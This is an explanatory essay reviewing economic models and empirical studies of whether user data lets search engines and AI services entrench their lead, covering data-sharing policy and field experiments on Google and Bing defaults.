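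In the model, a firm that is dominant enough in its original market enters a connected one if the entry costs aren't too high. The second market then tips as well, and its data may be useful in a third. The economists call this a domino effect. A firm might also enter a market that looks unprofitable on its own because the data it gathers there improves its original service. Established firms can protect themselves by improving their products early, so that a newcomer would have to spend too much to offer an acceptable substitute.

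This gives a mechanism for Pasquale's 2013 warning that Google could use general search to gain power over specialised fields. A weakness is that Prüfer and Schottmüller assume the connection between two markets, and Hagiu and Wright cite a case where it was missing. An interviewer asked the founder of x.ai, which made a software agent that arranged meetings by email, whether Google's huge store of emails and calendars was a threat. He replied that Google had no data for this purpose, because nobody had yet recorded how people answer when a software agent proposes a time. A founder has reason to play down a threat from Google, but his example shows that a firm can know a great deal about people and still lack the data for a particular task.

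### When firms also compete on price

Hagiu and Wright published the final version of their model in 2023. A product is again worth s + f(N), its value without learning plus the value added by what the firm has learned from N past customers. Unlike the two firms in *Competing with Big Data*, theirs set prices. Customers are all alike, so in each period they all buy from whichever firm offers the better deal. Because one firm always has the whole market, the model can't show whether a market will tip. They designed it to show which firm wins and whether that firm should win.

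Two hypothetical traffic apps charge yearly subscriptions and cost the same to run. The incumbent has learned all it can from past drivers, which makes its app worth an extra $10 a year to each driver. The entrant has learned nothing, but it has clearer maps, worth $2 a year, and could learn everything the incumbent knows by serving drivers for one year. In the first year, its app is worth $8 less than the incumbent's, so if the incumbent charges cost, the entrant has to charge $8 below cost. From the second year, its app is worth $2 more, and it can charge $2 above cost every year. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, those later profits are worth $18 today. That is more than the $8 first-year loss, so the entrant wins despite starting with no data.

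If its maps were worth only 50 cents more, it would have to lose $9.50 to gain $4.50, and it would stay out. The general rule that Hagiu and Wright derive is that the entrant wins if

s(entrant) − s(incumbent) ≥ Δ

where Δ is the incumbent's advantage from learning, averaged over all future years with less weight on the later ones. Here the incumbent is $10 ahead for one year, and the first year carries a tenth of the total weight, so Δ is $1. A firm with less data can even have the advantage in learning, if it learns faster or has a higher ceiling. The firm that wins once goes on winning, as in the data feedback loop, but it is always the firm that creates the most value over time.

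This reassuring result holds only if prices can fall far enough. If both apps had to be free, drivers would compare $10 with $2 and choose the incumbent, and the entrant would never get to learn. Hagiu and Wright acknowledge that the wrong firm can win when prices are fixed at zero. Prüfer and Schottmüller assume a free service throughout and find that an entrant no more efficient than the incumbent has to win over half of all users with its first investment. An entrant with better technology may therefore fail or never try. The incumbent could buy it and combine the technology with its own data, but would still have no competitor to push it to improve.

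General web search is usually free, so on this point it looks more like the second model. A new search engine could spend money in other ways, for example by paying phone makers to be the default, but it would be bidding against a leader with far more advertising revenue.

Even when the best firm wins, its customers may gain little from what it learns. From the second year, the entrant's app is worth $12 more than an app with the old maps and no traffic data, but drivers keep only $10 of that because the incumbent would have offered them $10. Hagiu and Wright show that customers can even be worse off as the winner learns, because a rival that still hopes to win sells below cost but cuts back these offers as it falls further behind.

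### Learning about one customer

For within-user learning, N is the number of times one customer has used the product. Suppose a thermostat's knowledge of its owner's habits is worth $5 a year to her. An otherwise identical new thermostat would have to be $5 cheaper in its first year before she would consider it, so her switching cost is $5.

Hagiu and Wright find that, given the same learning curves, the same firm wins whether it learns from all its customers together or from each one separately, but it earns less when it learns from each separately. A customer who thinks ahead knows that after a year with one firm, she will find its rival's offers less useful, so she demands a better price before she commits, a discount that customers who don't think ahead fail to get. Pasquale believes that most people don't compare services, let alone plan several years ahead. If he is right, personal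 data is more profitable for a platform than the basic version of the model suggests.

Customers have a reason to worry about what others will choose in the same year only when a service learns in both ways. Suppose two free services start with no data. What a service learns from everybody is worth 3 a round to each user once everybody has used it, and what it learns about one person is worth 2 to her after she has used it once. She expects all the others to choose the incumbent. She could try the newcomer for one round and then join them, but this would delay the incumbent's learning about her by a round, a loss worth 1.8 today at the same discount as before. If the newcomer is better, but by less than 1.8, she may still choose the incumbent, and so may everyone else, although they would all gain by moving to the newcomer together.

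This coordination problem requires both kinds of learning. A customer could try the newcomer and return at no loss if the product didn't learn from her own use, and she wouldn't care where other customers went unless it learned from them too. The problem also depends on customers thinking ahead about which product will improve faster, and Hagiu and Wright doubt that ordinary consumers do. A company choosing software for the next five years is more likely to do so.

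### Small firms that grow, and early leads that last

The entrant with the clearer maps needs backers to fund its first year. If they valued a dollar next year at only 75 cents today, its later profits would be worth $6 to them now, and they would not put up the $8. *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of firms that build up data as an asset. Size differences between firms widen because large firms generate more data and invest more in experiments. But small firms that use data well can overtake traditional ones if they can finance their early losses. No firm in this model is large enough to influence prices, so it describes an industry of many competitors better than a contest between Google and Bing.

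*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2022) explains why the loop might be strong at first and weak later. It treats data as information that makes a firm's forecasts more precise. A firm with little data forecasts badly, sells little and so collects little, and each improvement in its forecasts helps it grow. But a forecast can't be better than perfect, and some events are random, so extra data eventually adds almost nothing. When someone estimates an average from independent observations, for example, going from one observation to ten cuts the variance of the estimate by 90%, while going from ten to 100 removes only another 9% of the original variance. This supports the idea of a ceiling, at least for a service that mainly predicts something that doesn't change much.

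Diminishing returns may still not protect a rival that falls slightly behind. *Competing Bandits* (2020) models competing firms that use bandit algorithms, which learn by trying different options and recording what happens. To learn, such an algorithm must sometimes show people a result that it doesn't know to be good. That makes the service a little worse today, so some users leave and the firm has fewer people to learn from, a cycle the paper calls a death spiral. The paper argues that arguments from diminishing returns consider a firm learning alone, whereas a competing firm can lose the users who would have supplied its next data. In earlier simulations, *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) found that even a small data advantage gave one of two firms substantial market power in the long run.

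The two papers also found that a head start can be good for innovation, whereas *Competing with Big Data* predicts the opposite for a dominant firm. The results differ because the models define innovation differently. In the bandit models, it means adopting a better way of learning, which temporarily hurts a firm's reputation. A firm that starts before its rivals can withstand that loss. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, innovation costs money and brings a monopolist no extra revenue. Search engines innovate in both ways, so neither result settles whether a dominant one will keep improving.

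### Models of AI services

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a data feedback loop in businesses that build on AI systems. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic supplies a general AI model, and another company adapts it for its own customers, as the makers of the programming tool Cursor do. As people use the product, that company learns where the model does well and where it fails, so it can adapt the same developer's next model at lower cost. In the basic version of the theory, this experience is useless with a rival developer's model. This feedback loop works like within-user learning, except that the user is a business. The theory doesn't include AI models that improve with use, so it doesn't address whether conversations with a chatbot make the chatbot better for everyone.

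The developer chooses its fee and how open to be. Openness includes good documentation, useful tools and, at the far end, letting others download the trained model. It makes adaptation cheaper now, but it also makes it easier to move to a competitor who arrives in the second round. The developer keeps its customer if

kQ ≥ η

where Q is how much people used the product in the first round, k is how much the business learned from each unit of use, and η is the developer's openness. Xu and colleagues identify three strategies. When learning is weak, the developer is fully open, charges a high fee and lets the customer go. When it is somewhat stronger, the developer still charges the high fee but becomes less open, which makes leaving harder. When it is very strong, the developer cuts its fee so that the business uses the AI model heavily and learns enough to stay, and it can then afford to be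 more open again.

A law that required full openness could therefore backfire. A developer that could no longer keep its customer would stop offering the low fee, and businesses might adapt its model less in the first round. This loss can exceed the later gain from easier switching, a result that Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. The trap can disappear if businesses can transfer their experience to a competitor's model. To measure how much prior use matters, the researchers propose giving similar teams different amounts of practice with one developer's AI model, then comparing what it costs them to adapt it to new tasks at the same quality. The basic version of their theory assumes that the competitor enters the market, so it can't show whether the loop would have kept the competitor out. In an extension, the competitor decides whether to pay to enter, and this can change which strategy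 is best for the developer.

*Beyond Private or Public* (2025) comes closer to Pasquale's argument. It tracks the number of people who use a large language model and the developer's stock of data. If data network effects are strong enough, small initial differences can grow until one firm dominates. As in the worked example, this outcome depends on whether the effect passes a threshold, and the proof doesn't establish whether it does for any real chatbot.

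*A Market for Accuracy* (2025) gives more encouraging results for a model in which firms compete for users through the accuracy of their predictions. Competition in the model settles down quickly, and the market is usually efficient and good for users. Firms that maximise accuracy without considering what their competitors offer can harm both themselves and their users. This makes sense because a small firm may gain more by being right where the leader is wrong than by repeating the leader's correct answers. Specialising in this way could win it users and data that it would keep despite the leader's size.

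### Would mandatory data sharing help?

Prüfer and Schottmüller analyse a law that makes competitors share anonymised user data. Each firm can then improve its service at the same cost as if it had served every user, so the term αx(1 − D) drops out of its costs. This removes the cause of tipping, because having more users no longer makes the next improvement cheaper. Both firms can stay in the market and keep investing, and the larger one has at least as much reason to innovate as before. The effect on overall welfare is uncertain, because two firms now pay for improvements that one could have made. Their calculations suggest that the benefits outweigh this duplicated spending when data matters a lot.

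Prüfer argues in *Competition Policy and Data Sharing on Data-driven Markets* that other remedies leave the cause of tipping in place. If a court split a search engine into two identical companies, only one could keep the familiar web address. That small head start would bring it more users and more data, and the market would tip again, as it did in the worked example, which began with a lead of one percentage point. Letting people take their own data to a competitor doesn't help much either, since the first company keeps its copy and everything it has learned by combining millions of people's records. A law that forced firms to reveal their algorithms would discourage them from paying researchers to write better ones.

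This last objection also applies to sharing clicks, unless clicks cost nothing to collect. Prüfer and Schottmüller treat them as a free by-product of use. In Hagiu and Wright's model, however, firms pay for data by selling below cost, and the traffic apps example shows how a sharing law could weaken that early competition. If the incumbent must hand over its data at the end of the first year, the entrant no longer needs to lose $8 on each driver to learn what the incumbent knows, so it waits. The incumbent can then charge $8 more in the first year than it could have without the law. From the second year the entrant wins, and drivers pay what they would have paid anyway, so the law leaves each of them $8 worse off overall.

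Drivers gain from the law if the entrant's maps are no better than the incumbent's. Without the law, the entrant does not compete seriously, and the incumbent charges drivers the full $10 that its traffic data is worth to them. With the law, the two apps are equally good from the second year, competition pushes the price down to cost, and each driver is $10 a year better off. The one-off loss of $8 occurs only because the first entrant was strong enough to win without help. Hagiu and Wright conclude that sharing benefits customers when the firm receiving the data is far enough behind. Regulators are also most likely to consider sharing in that situation, so their objection is narrower than it first appears. Sharing is riskier for customers when learning is personal, because without sharing, firms would have competed harder for each customer.

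| Model | How firms get user data | What mandatory sharing achieves | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Free, in proportion to their users | The quality gap closes if firms share enough | Nothing, because the firms make no decisions |
| Prüfer and Schottmüller | Free, as a by-product of use | Both firms can improve at the same cost, so the market need not tip | Two firms pay for similar improvements |
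| Hagiu and Wright | By selling cheaply to win customers | The weaker firm catches up and later prices may fall | The weaker firm competes less before it gets the data |

For a free search engine, the danger that Hagiu and Wright describe is probably smaller, because an entrant has no subscription price to cut. But the entrant may compete for users in other ways, such as building special features or paying for distribution, and the promise of free data could weaken those efforts too. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) describes a firm that wants the data it shares to weaken a rival's efforts. The firm chooses how much data to give to a competing AI company, which then decides whether to buy better data from experts. In one of the two outcomes, the firm shares just enough that buying the expert data isn't worthwhile.

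Firms might also agree to share data without a law. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, prove that firms competing on the quality of their predictions can always find a deal that benefits them all. Suppose 80% of the leader's visitors accept its recommendation and 60% of its rival's do, and that all their data together would give either firm 84%. The leader would lose customers if both firms got all the data. Under the proposed contract, the leader gets all of its rival's data and reaches 84%, while the rival gets only enough to reach 63%. Both make more sales, but the ratio between their acceptance rates is still four to three, so their relative market shares don't change. In a test on hotel recommendations, firms gained most when they started with similar amounts of data. Voluntary deals therefore seem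 least promising where one firm has most of the data, and even a successful deal would not reduce that firm's relative lead in users.

Laws that restrict data can also favour the leader. Hagiu and Wright argue that a privacy rule that slows learning equally for all firms does the most harm to a firm that still has much to learn. It would barely affect an incumbent that has already learned all it can.

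The models have conflicting implications for the timing of a sharing law. In Hagiu and Wright's model, firms compete less because they expect to get data later, so a single unforeseen transfer would avoid the problem. But a single transfer doesn't stop the loop that Prüfer and Schottmüller describe, since the leader soon starts collecting more data than its rival again. In the worked example, with L at 0.5, halving the quality gap once would delay tipping by only about 14 rounds. To prevent tipping, the firms would have to keep sharing every round. They would then expect the transfers, which weakens competition in Hagiu and Wright's model.

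## How much more data improves a service

In the worked example with two search engines, the market tipped only if L, the measure of how much user data helps, was large enough. Economists have tried to measure returns to data in real search engines, shops and news sites. Simply comparing common queries with rare ones doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the queries can also differ in how hard they are to answer. Almost any forecast will do for someone who types "weather", but the right cartridge for a discontinued tap might be hard to find even if thousands of people had already searched for it.

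*Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tracked new queries in the logs of two major search engines to approximate an ideal experiment, which would vary the amount of past data while holding a query's difficulty fixed. Among queries that grew to 1,000 or 2,000 clicks in a calendar year, the ranking of results improved by 2 to 3%, fastest while clicks were few. Newly published, better pages could also have improved the results, but He and colleagues found that the search engines had mostly moved the most relevant pages higher up.

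A gain of 2 to 3% is small, but it leaves out the benefit of data from related queries. If people who type two different phrases click the same page, the phrases probably mean the same thing, and the search engine can use its records of one to answer the other. He and colleagues found that scale helps to make these links, so a large search engine can have useful data even for a new query. The 2 to 3% also covers only queries that became moderately popular, and most queries never do. Microsoft, which has an interest in showing that Google's size matters, published the paper on its research site.

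### The Cliqz experiment

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues came much closer to the ideal experiment in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025). They persuaded Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, to answer the same queries with different amounts of its own click data. Cliqz did not personalise the results. The paper's supplement describes the company as privacy-oriented and majority-owned by the publisher Hubert Burda Media.

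One night in April 2020, Cliqz produced results for 5,000 queries using twelve different amounts of its data, from all of it down to 0.1%. Its algorithm and web index stayed the same. The researchers also collected Google's and Bing's results for the same queries. Two research assistants and more than 500 online workers in Germany rated the top five results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

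For popular queries (the top 5%), the quality of Cliqz's results stopped rising once it used about 20% of its data, and its results were then about as good as Google's. For rare queries (the other 95%, which made up 74% of all searches), quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all its data. Google's results, by contrast, were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones.

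Klein and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted how many of Cliqz's top five results matched Google's. Even for the most popular queries, the overlap reached only about 65%, although the raters liked both sets equally. Many queries have more than five good results, so a search engine can be as good as Google without returning the same ones.

These results suggest that Google's lead doesn't come only from having better engineers, since a small company's engineers could match it where they had enough data. They don't show how much of the gap on rare queries comes from data. Google's algorithm may be especially good at rare queries, and nobody has tested whether Cliqz would have caught up if it had received Google's records.

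The researchers call their estimates conservative, because an algorithm trained on less data would have done worse than the unchanged one they tested. But their method of reducing the data may have overstated the value of data for rare queries. They multiplied the number of clicks on each page by the share of data they wanted to keep, then rounded down. At 50%, a page with ten clicks kept five, but a page with one click lost it. If Cliqz had been half its size, it would still have recorded about half of those single clicks. If many pages had only one click, the experiment overestimates the value of the last half of the data.

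The search frequencies also suggest that rare queries differ from popular ones in more than the amount of data available. The least popular queries in the "popular" group averaged 3.2 searches a week. With a fifth of the data, that falls to less than one, yet Cliqz had already reached its best quality on these queries. The rarest queries averaged one search a week with all the data, and their results were much worse. This may be partly because a query that appeared once in the sample week had not appeared at all in most earlier weeks. Other rare queries are probably just hard to answer, and more clicks would help less with those.

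Jens Prüfer, one of the four economists, had already argued for mandatory data sharing in *Competing with Big Data*. The experiment supports the assumption in that paper's model that user data makes it easier to improve a search engine, but only for queries where the smaller firm is short of data.

### One curve, different queries

Researchers who want to predict how much data a machine learning system will need often fit a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) lists four formulas with this general shape. One of them, a power law, can show why some studies find that data hardly matters and others find that it matters a great deal. Suppose the chance that a search engine puts the right page first is, in per cent,

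90 − 60/√n

where n is the number of past clicks on that query. The numbers are invented. The leader has 100 times as many clicks as its rival on every query.

| Query | Rival's clicks | Rival's chance of success | Leader's clicks | Leader's chance of success | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "weather" | 10,000 | 89.4% | 1,000,000 | 89.9% | 0.5 |
| "dripping tap repair" | 100 | 84% | 10,000 | 89.4% | 5.4 |
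| Cartridge for one discontinued tap | 1 | 30% | 100 | 84% | 54 |

If the rival doubled its clicks, it would gain about 0.2 points on the weather query and almost 18 on the cartridge query, even though both follow the same curve. An economist who studied only one of them would conclude either that more data is nearly worthless or that no rival could compete without it.

Search engines can narrow the gap by using clicks from similar queries, as Cliqz did. If each engine added eight such clicks for every one of its own, the rival would have nine clicks for the cartridge and the leader 900. Their chances of success would be 70% and 88%, and the gap would fall from 54 percentage points to 18.

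*The Myth of Data Monopoly* (Kennedy, 2017), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, uses political polling to argue that extra data soon loses its value. This is true of a national poll, which gains little accuracy after the first few thousand people. But a general search engine is more like a pollster who has to predict the vote in every village, where a national sample of a few thousand would include nobody from most villages.

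### What happens when old records go

The best-known evidence that data matters little is Chiou and Tucker's *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017). In 2008 the European Commission's advisers on data protection asked search engines to keep their logs for less time. Yahoo cut the period from 13 months to three that December, and Microsoft cut Bing's from 18 months to six in January 2010. If the missing records had made the results worse, more people should have repeated their search or switched to another search site.

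Chiou and Tucker looked for this in data on where British users went after leaving each search engine. They compared the search engine that changed its policy with those that did not, and found no detectable effect. On average, each search site in the data received 0.85% of the clicks leaving a search engine. In the two months after Bing's change, that share fell by an estimated 0.05 or so percentage points, which would suggest slightly better results if it were not just noise.

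The estimate for Yahoo was also close to zero, but its margin of error was about 0.24 points either way. Repeat searches could therefore have risen by roughly a quarter without the study detecting it. Chiou and Tucker acknowledge that their measure may miss finer changes in quality. They also disclose that Tucker had received money from Google for other research, though not for this study.

A more serious problem is that the companies could remove identifying details and still keep the queries and clicks. Microsoft said it would delete the internet address attached to each query, and Yahoo said it would make its records anonymous. *Yahoo! Data Retention*, by the American digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, also describes the limits as applying to logs in "identifiable form". A search engine could follow such a policy and still know that most people who typed "dripping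 tap repair" two years ago had clicked a certain page. Chiou and Tucker therefore tested whether old personal histories help, and their result doesn't conflict with the finding that Cliqz needed more clicks on rare queries.

Yahoo went back to keeping logs for 18 months in April 2011. It said it needed more data on people's behaviour to compete, for example by recommending products and choosing news stories for them. This suggests Yahoo thought old histories were useful, though perhaps more for its other services than for search. Chiou and Tucker found no detectable effect on search from this change either.

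They suggest that old data may be a poor guide because so many people want recent news. They also cite Google's 2008 statement that 20% of the searches it received each day were ones it had not received in the previous 90 days. Even Google has no recent record of these exact queries, which limits how much its data helps, but a company with more data on similar queries is better placed to guess what the new ones mean.

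How fast data ages depends on the task. *Time and the Value of Data* (2022) reports that training data for models that predict the next word in a text lost half its value in about seven to eight years. This means that a model trained on text that old did about as well as one trained on half as much new text. Language changes more slowly than news. In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, a study of recommendations on a news site, performance soon fell when the algorithm's personal data was out of date.

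Because data ages, a newcomer doesn't have to match everything the leader has ever collected, but a single purchase of data is also less useful. Santesteban and Longpre (2020), in *How Big Data Confers Market Power to Big Tech*, argue that the real advantage is a continuous supply. They use the term "concept drift" for changes in the relationship between what a system observes and what it predicts. Someone who typed "corona" in 2018 may have wanted a beer, but by 2020 most people wanted news of the virus. A company with many users would have noticed the change within hours.

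### More people and longer personal histories

Most of these studies treat clicks as roughly interchangeable. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found that a click is more useful to a search engine that already has data about the person who clicked. Suppose some people who search for a tap cartridge are plumbers. Without search histories, the search engine's data show only that some people click on a trade supplier and others on a video. If it can recognise likely plumbers by their earlier searches, it can show the supplier to the next plumber and the video to everybody else.

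Schäfer and Sapi studied about 80 million Yahoo searches from July 2010, for about 67,000 different queries. They counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result. In their 2019 draft, *Data Network Effects*, they compared queries that at first had a 25% success rate. After 10,000 searches, the rate had risen by about 8 percentage points if the people searching had long histories with Yahoo, and by 4.8 points if they had short ones. In both groups, the gains shrank as searches accumulated.

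In Hagiu and Wright's terms, within-user learning made across-user learning faster. A study that measures only one may therefore understate how much a large company gains from its data. *Learning from Data and Network Effects* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2020) concludes that a search engine with longer user histories may improve faster than an equally efficient rival with just as many users. Search engines that promise privacy give up some of this advantage. It is also missing from the Cliqz experiment, which used unpersonalised results.

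This evidence is weaker than an experiment, because nobody assigned long or short histories at random. People who use a search engine often may enter different queries, and those may be easier to learn from. Schäfer and Sapi reduce this problem by comparing queries that started at the same quality, but they can't remove it. Their data also covered only one month of a random sample of searches, in which a "long" average history was about five searches and a "short" one about three. Sapi worked for the European Commission's competition department, but he did the study as personal research.

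Chiou and Tucker, by contrast, saw no harm when search engines stopped keeping old personal histories. Yahoo still had three months of each person's searches after its change, and Bing had six, so both results could be true if recent history is useful and older history adds little. Schäfer and Sapi also measured success for each query, while Chiou and Tucker had to infer quality from traffic to whole websites.

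Hema Yoganarasimhan studied the use of each person's search history to rank results at Yandex, a Russian search engine. According to Schäfer and Sapi's draft, she also found that personal data was important for good predictions but that each addition to a user's history helped less than the last. Because her study measures learning from each user's own history, it is better evidence of why someone might stay with a search engine than of how much the engine gains from having millions of other users.

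On the news site in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, personal data was much more effective than data about readers in general, though its returns also diminished quickly. A larger user base increased engagement only among people whose reading was close to average. Data from a million more football fans, for example, would do little to help the site predict what a reader of opera reviews wants next. In search, by contrast, unusual queries benefit most from more data, because a search engine with more users receives more searches for rare items such as a discontinued tap.

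An experiment on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba shows how valuable personal data can be as a whole. It involved 550,000 users, according to the business school CKGSB (2024), where the lead researcher, Sun Tianshu, teaches. When the researchers stopped using personal data to recommend products to some of these users, they browsed and bought significantly less. The experiment compared having personal data with having none, so it can't show whether a shop with two years of history does better than one with six months.

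### Longer records and more products at Amazon

Patrick Bajari and three colleagues studied Amazon's forecasts of its retail sales. Amazon can add data to a forecast by tracking the same product for longer or by including other products in the same category. As Klein and colleagues report, the forecasts became more accurate as the records grew longer, though the gains shrank, and adding products in the same category made no noticeable difference.

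The Amazon result is what one would expect if each product has its own sales pattern. A second year of sales shows whether people buy more of a particular kettle every December, and the sales of a thousand other kettles may add little to that. But in search, two phrases can mean the same thing, so what people click after typing one is good evidence about the other. The Amazon result is therefore not a reason to expect that search engines learn little from related queries.

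The Amazon study also has limited bearing on competition between shops. Amazon already sold a great many products, so the study is weak evidence about a shop that sells fifty and wants to add fifty more. Better sales forecasts also help a company order the right amount of stock. Customers may notice that fewer things are out of stock, but the link from better data to more use is less direct than on a search results page.

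### Can a rival get the data elsewhere?

Kennedy argues more broadly that collecting a lot of data doesn't protect a company from competition. Data is non-rival, meaning that one firm can use it without leaving less for others. People can give their age and email address to as many websites as they like. The travel app Citymapper and Google both use open data for navigation without hindering each other. There are also often several ways to learn the same thing, as when mobile phones replaced sensors in the road as a source of traffic data.

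Kennedy also quotes the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, who argue that data gives a company a lasting advantage only if it is rare, valuable and hard to imitate, and has no substitute. Much of what companies know about their customers would fail this test. An advertiser, for example, can learn someone's age from many sources.

Click-and-query data comes much closer to passing that test. Any number of search engines could use Google's 13 months of click records at once without depleting them, but Google doesn't let them. Klein and colleagues argue that large search engines should have to share such data because non-rival data costs little to share, but being non-rival doesn't by itself give competitors access.

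A newcomer can't buy a record of how people use its own service, because that record doesn't exist until they use it. A new search engine might buy a list of popular websites or a survey of what people like, but neither would show which link people choose when they search for an obscure tap part and see a particular page of results. According to the founder of x.ai, even Google had no such record for software that arranges meetings.

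Kennedy replies that many industries are expensive to enter, and that nobody calls it unfair that a new carmaker must build a factory before it sells a car. But a carmaker can raise money and build the factory before it needs customers, while a new search engine has to attract people with worse results before it can collect the clicks that would improve them.

Cliqz found a partial way around this problem. Its browser and its Firefox add-on anonymously recorded what people searched for on any search engine, including Google, and which results they chose. Cliqz could thus learn from Google's results without Google's permission, which Pasquale thought practically impossible. But it learned only from people who had installed its software. They made enough searches for Cliqz to match Google on common queries, but only about one a week for each of the rarest queries.

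A smaller company can also pay the leader for its predictions. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment with a Chinese technology company that was developing a search product. The company's app suggested ways to complete a query as users typed, and the company paid the leading search engine for some of these suggestions. For 108 days in 2021, it stopped using the leader's suggestions for about half of 2.4 million users, chosen at random.

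Those users clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often than the others. The loss was 8 to 9% in the first three weeks but only about 4% by the end. It was smaller for queries on which the company had more data of its own. Lei and colleagues think that relying on the leader had slowed this learning, perhaps because each click on one of the leader's suggestions was a missed chance to test the company's own. They call the evidence for this explanation suggestive.

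The experiment partly supports both sides. The leader's suggestions were worth paying for, and the company recovered about half of the loss within four months. However, the company's own suggestions already reached about 100 million people a month, so it could collect data far faster than most newcomers. Because the leader supplied finished suggestions without the records behind them, Lei and colleagues can't separate the value of the leader's data from the value of its algorithm. A company that buys suggestions this way also depends on the leader's willingness to sell them.

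Sceptics also say, rightly, that data is worth little without the skill to use it. But Cliqz evidently had considerable skill, since its results for common queries were as good as Google's. The measurements in search and at Amazon show diminishing returns to data over the ranges they cover. Even on Cliqz's rare queries, quality kept rising but by ever smaller amounts. Santesteban and Longpre therefore go too far when they argue that some of the platforms' applications have increasing returns, with each addition of data worth more than the last.

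### From better results to more users

All these studies measure clicks, ratings or the accuracy of forecasts, and none measures how many people switch search engines when results improve. They provide evidence about how much data helps and how fast it ages, but not about how attached people are to their own service, which also determined whether the market tipped in the worked example. An improvement of 2 to 3% might lead many people to switch if they are nearly indifferent between two search engines, but almost nobody if they never think about the choice.

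Klein and colleagues suggest that a moderate gap in quality could produce a huge gap in market share, because search engines are free and users have little reason to choose any but the best. In the experiment, raters put Google first, Bing second and Cliqz third, which was also the order of their market shares in Germany. But three companies are weak evidence of a pattern, and success could just as easily have led to quality. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing, though this doesn't show that a lack of data was the cause.

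Bing is the strongest example Klein and colleagues give of the limits of better algorithms. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and added the chatbot to Bing in February 2023. Worldwide market shares had hardly changed by September 2024. Klein and colleagues take this as a sign that a better algorithm is not enough to challenge a company with more data. But if Bing did improve and people still didn't switch, better results from shared data might not persuade them either.

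The researchers also surveyed people in the Netherlands, 538 of whom knew of search engines other than Google. The reasons they gave most often for using Google were that it has good results, is well known, and is the default on the device they use most. More data could help a rival with only the first. People's explanations can't show how much each reason matters, since someone who has never tried Bing may still believe that Google is better. Field experiments can separate the reasons by changing the default or paying people to try another search engine, then recording who stays with it.

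## What field experiments on users show

People who stay with Google because of a default setting, habit or a wrong belief about Bing add as much to its data as those who stay for better results. A company that kept its lead through default settings alone would still collect the most data, and an observer could easily mistake that data for the cause of the lead.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, separated these reasons in an experiment on Google and Bing. In March and April 2024 they recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Participants had to use Chrome or Edge on a desktop or laptop and install an extension that recorded where they searched. The results cover 1,461 people who kept the extension for two months, 96% of whom started with Google. Microsoft supplied Bing's search logs for a separate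 part of the research. Three of the five economists had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

### Choosing, trying and forgetting

The researchers randomly assigned Google users to groups. In one group, a survey asked people which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% switched away from Google, or about two people out of 149. The group is too small to rule out a true figure of 4 or 5%, but most users clearly don't stay with Google only because changing the setting is a nuisance.

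A second group was offered money to use Bing for two weeks, after which they made the same free choice. Most were offered $10. Of these, 58% switched, and a third of those who switched kept Bing when the payments ended. In the last week of the experiment, Bing still had 22% of searches in the group offered money, including those by people who had refused it, compared with 2.5% in the group that had only made a choice. Since the main difference between the groups was two weeks of using Bing, many people seem to have stayed with Google because they didn't know the alternative.

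Using Bing also changed people's opinions of it. At first, participants who took the $10 rated Google well above Bing, but two weeks later the gap had shrunk by about a third. Among those who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it (they could give both reasons). The second reason suggests that some people had preferred Google partly out of habit.

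People clicked on Bing's results about as often at the end of the two weeks as at the beginning, so there is no sign that Bing won users over by learning what each of them wanted. Those who stayed with Bing also gave up a search engine that may have had years of their searches for one that had two weeks of them. For these people, at least, what Google had learned from their own searches was not much of a barrier to switching.

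A third group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and nobody asked them to choose again afterwards. Bing's share of this group's searches settled at about 40%, compared with 22% in the group that had made a choice after the trial. Most of the difference probably comes from people who preferred Google but never changed the setting back. When the researchers asked people in the third group why they were still using Bing, 42% said that they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they preferred it.

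Default settings thus keep users because some forget to change them and others never find out what the alternative is like. Neither effect requires better data, and forgetting also helps Bing, which is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser. When the researchers asked Bing users to choose, 14% moved to Google, although this group had only 32 people.

### Do worse results drive people away?

The data feedback loop also requires people to use a service more when it improves. Allcott and colleagues tested this by making Bing worse. They used the browser extension to secretly reverse the order of the ordinary results on each Bing page for half of the Google users who had the $10 offer, so the best result went to the bottom. The share of searches in which these users clicked the top result fell from about 24% to about 8%, and they rated Bing lower than users who saw the normal order did.

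But they did not leave Bing in large numbers. Once they could choose freely again, Bing's share among them was 3.4 percentage points lower than among people who had seen the normal order. The margin of error runs from no effect to a drop of about 9 points.

Many people clicked whatever was near the top. With the normal order, the average click went to a result that Bing had ranked between first and second, but with the reversed order it went to one that Bing had ranked about fifth. This fits Pasquale's view that searchers often can't judge the results they get. *An engine not a camera* (2024) reports another experiment on Google and Bing, which found that position affects clicks more when a query has many possible results. A website that loses its place on the page may therefore lose visitors even if searchers notice nothing wrong.

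Reversing the order of results is a limited test of what data does, because the right page was still listed and people only had to scroll down to it. A search engine with too little data may never find the page for a discontinued tap cartridge, which could annoy people much more. Two weeks may also be too short for them to lose patience.

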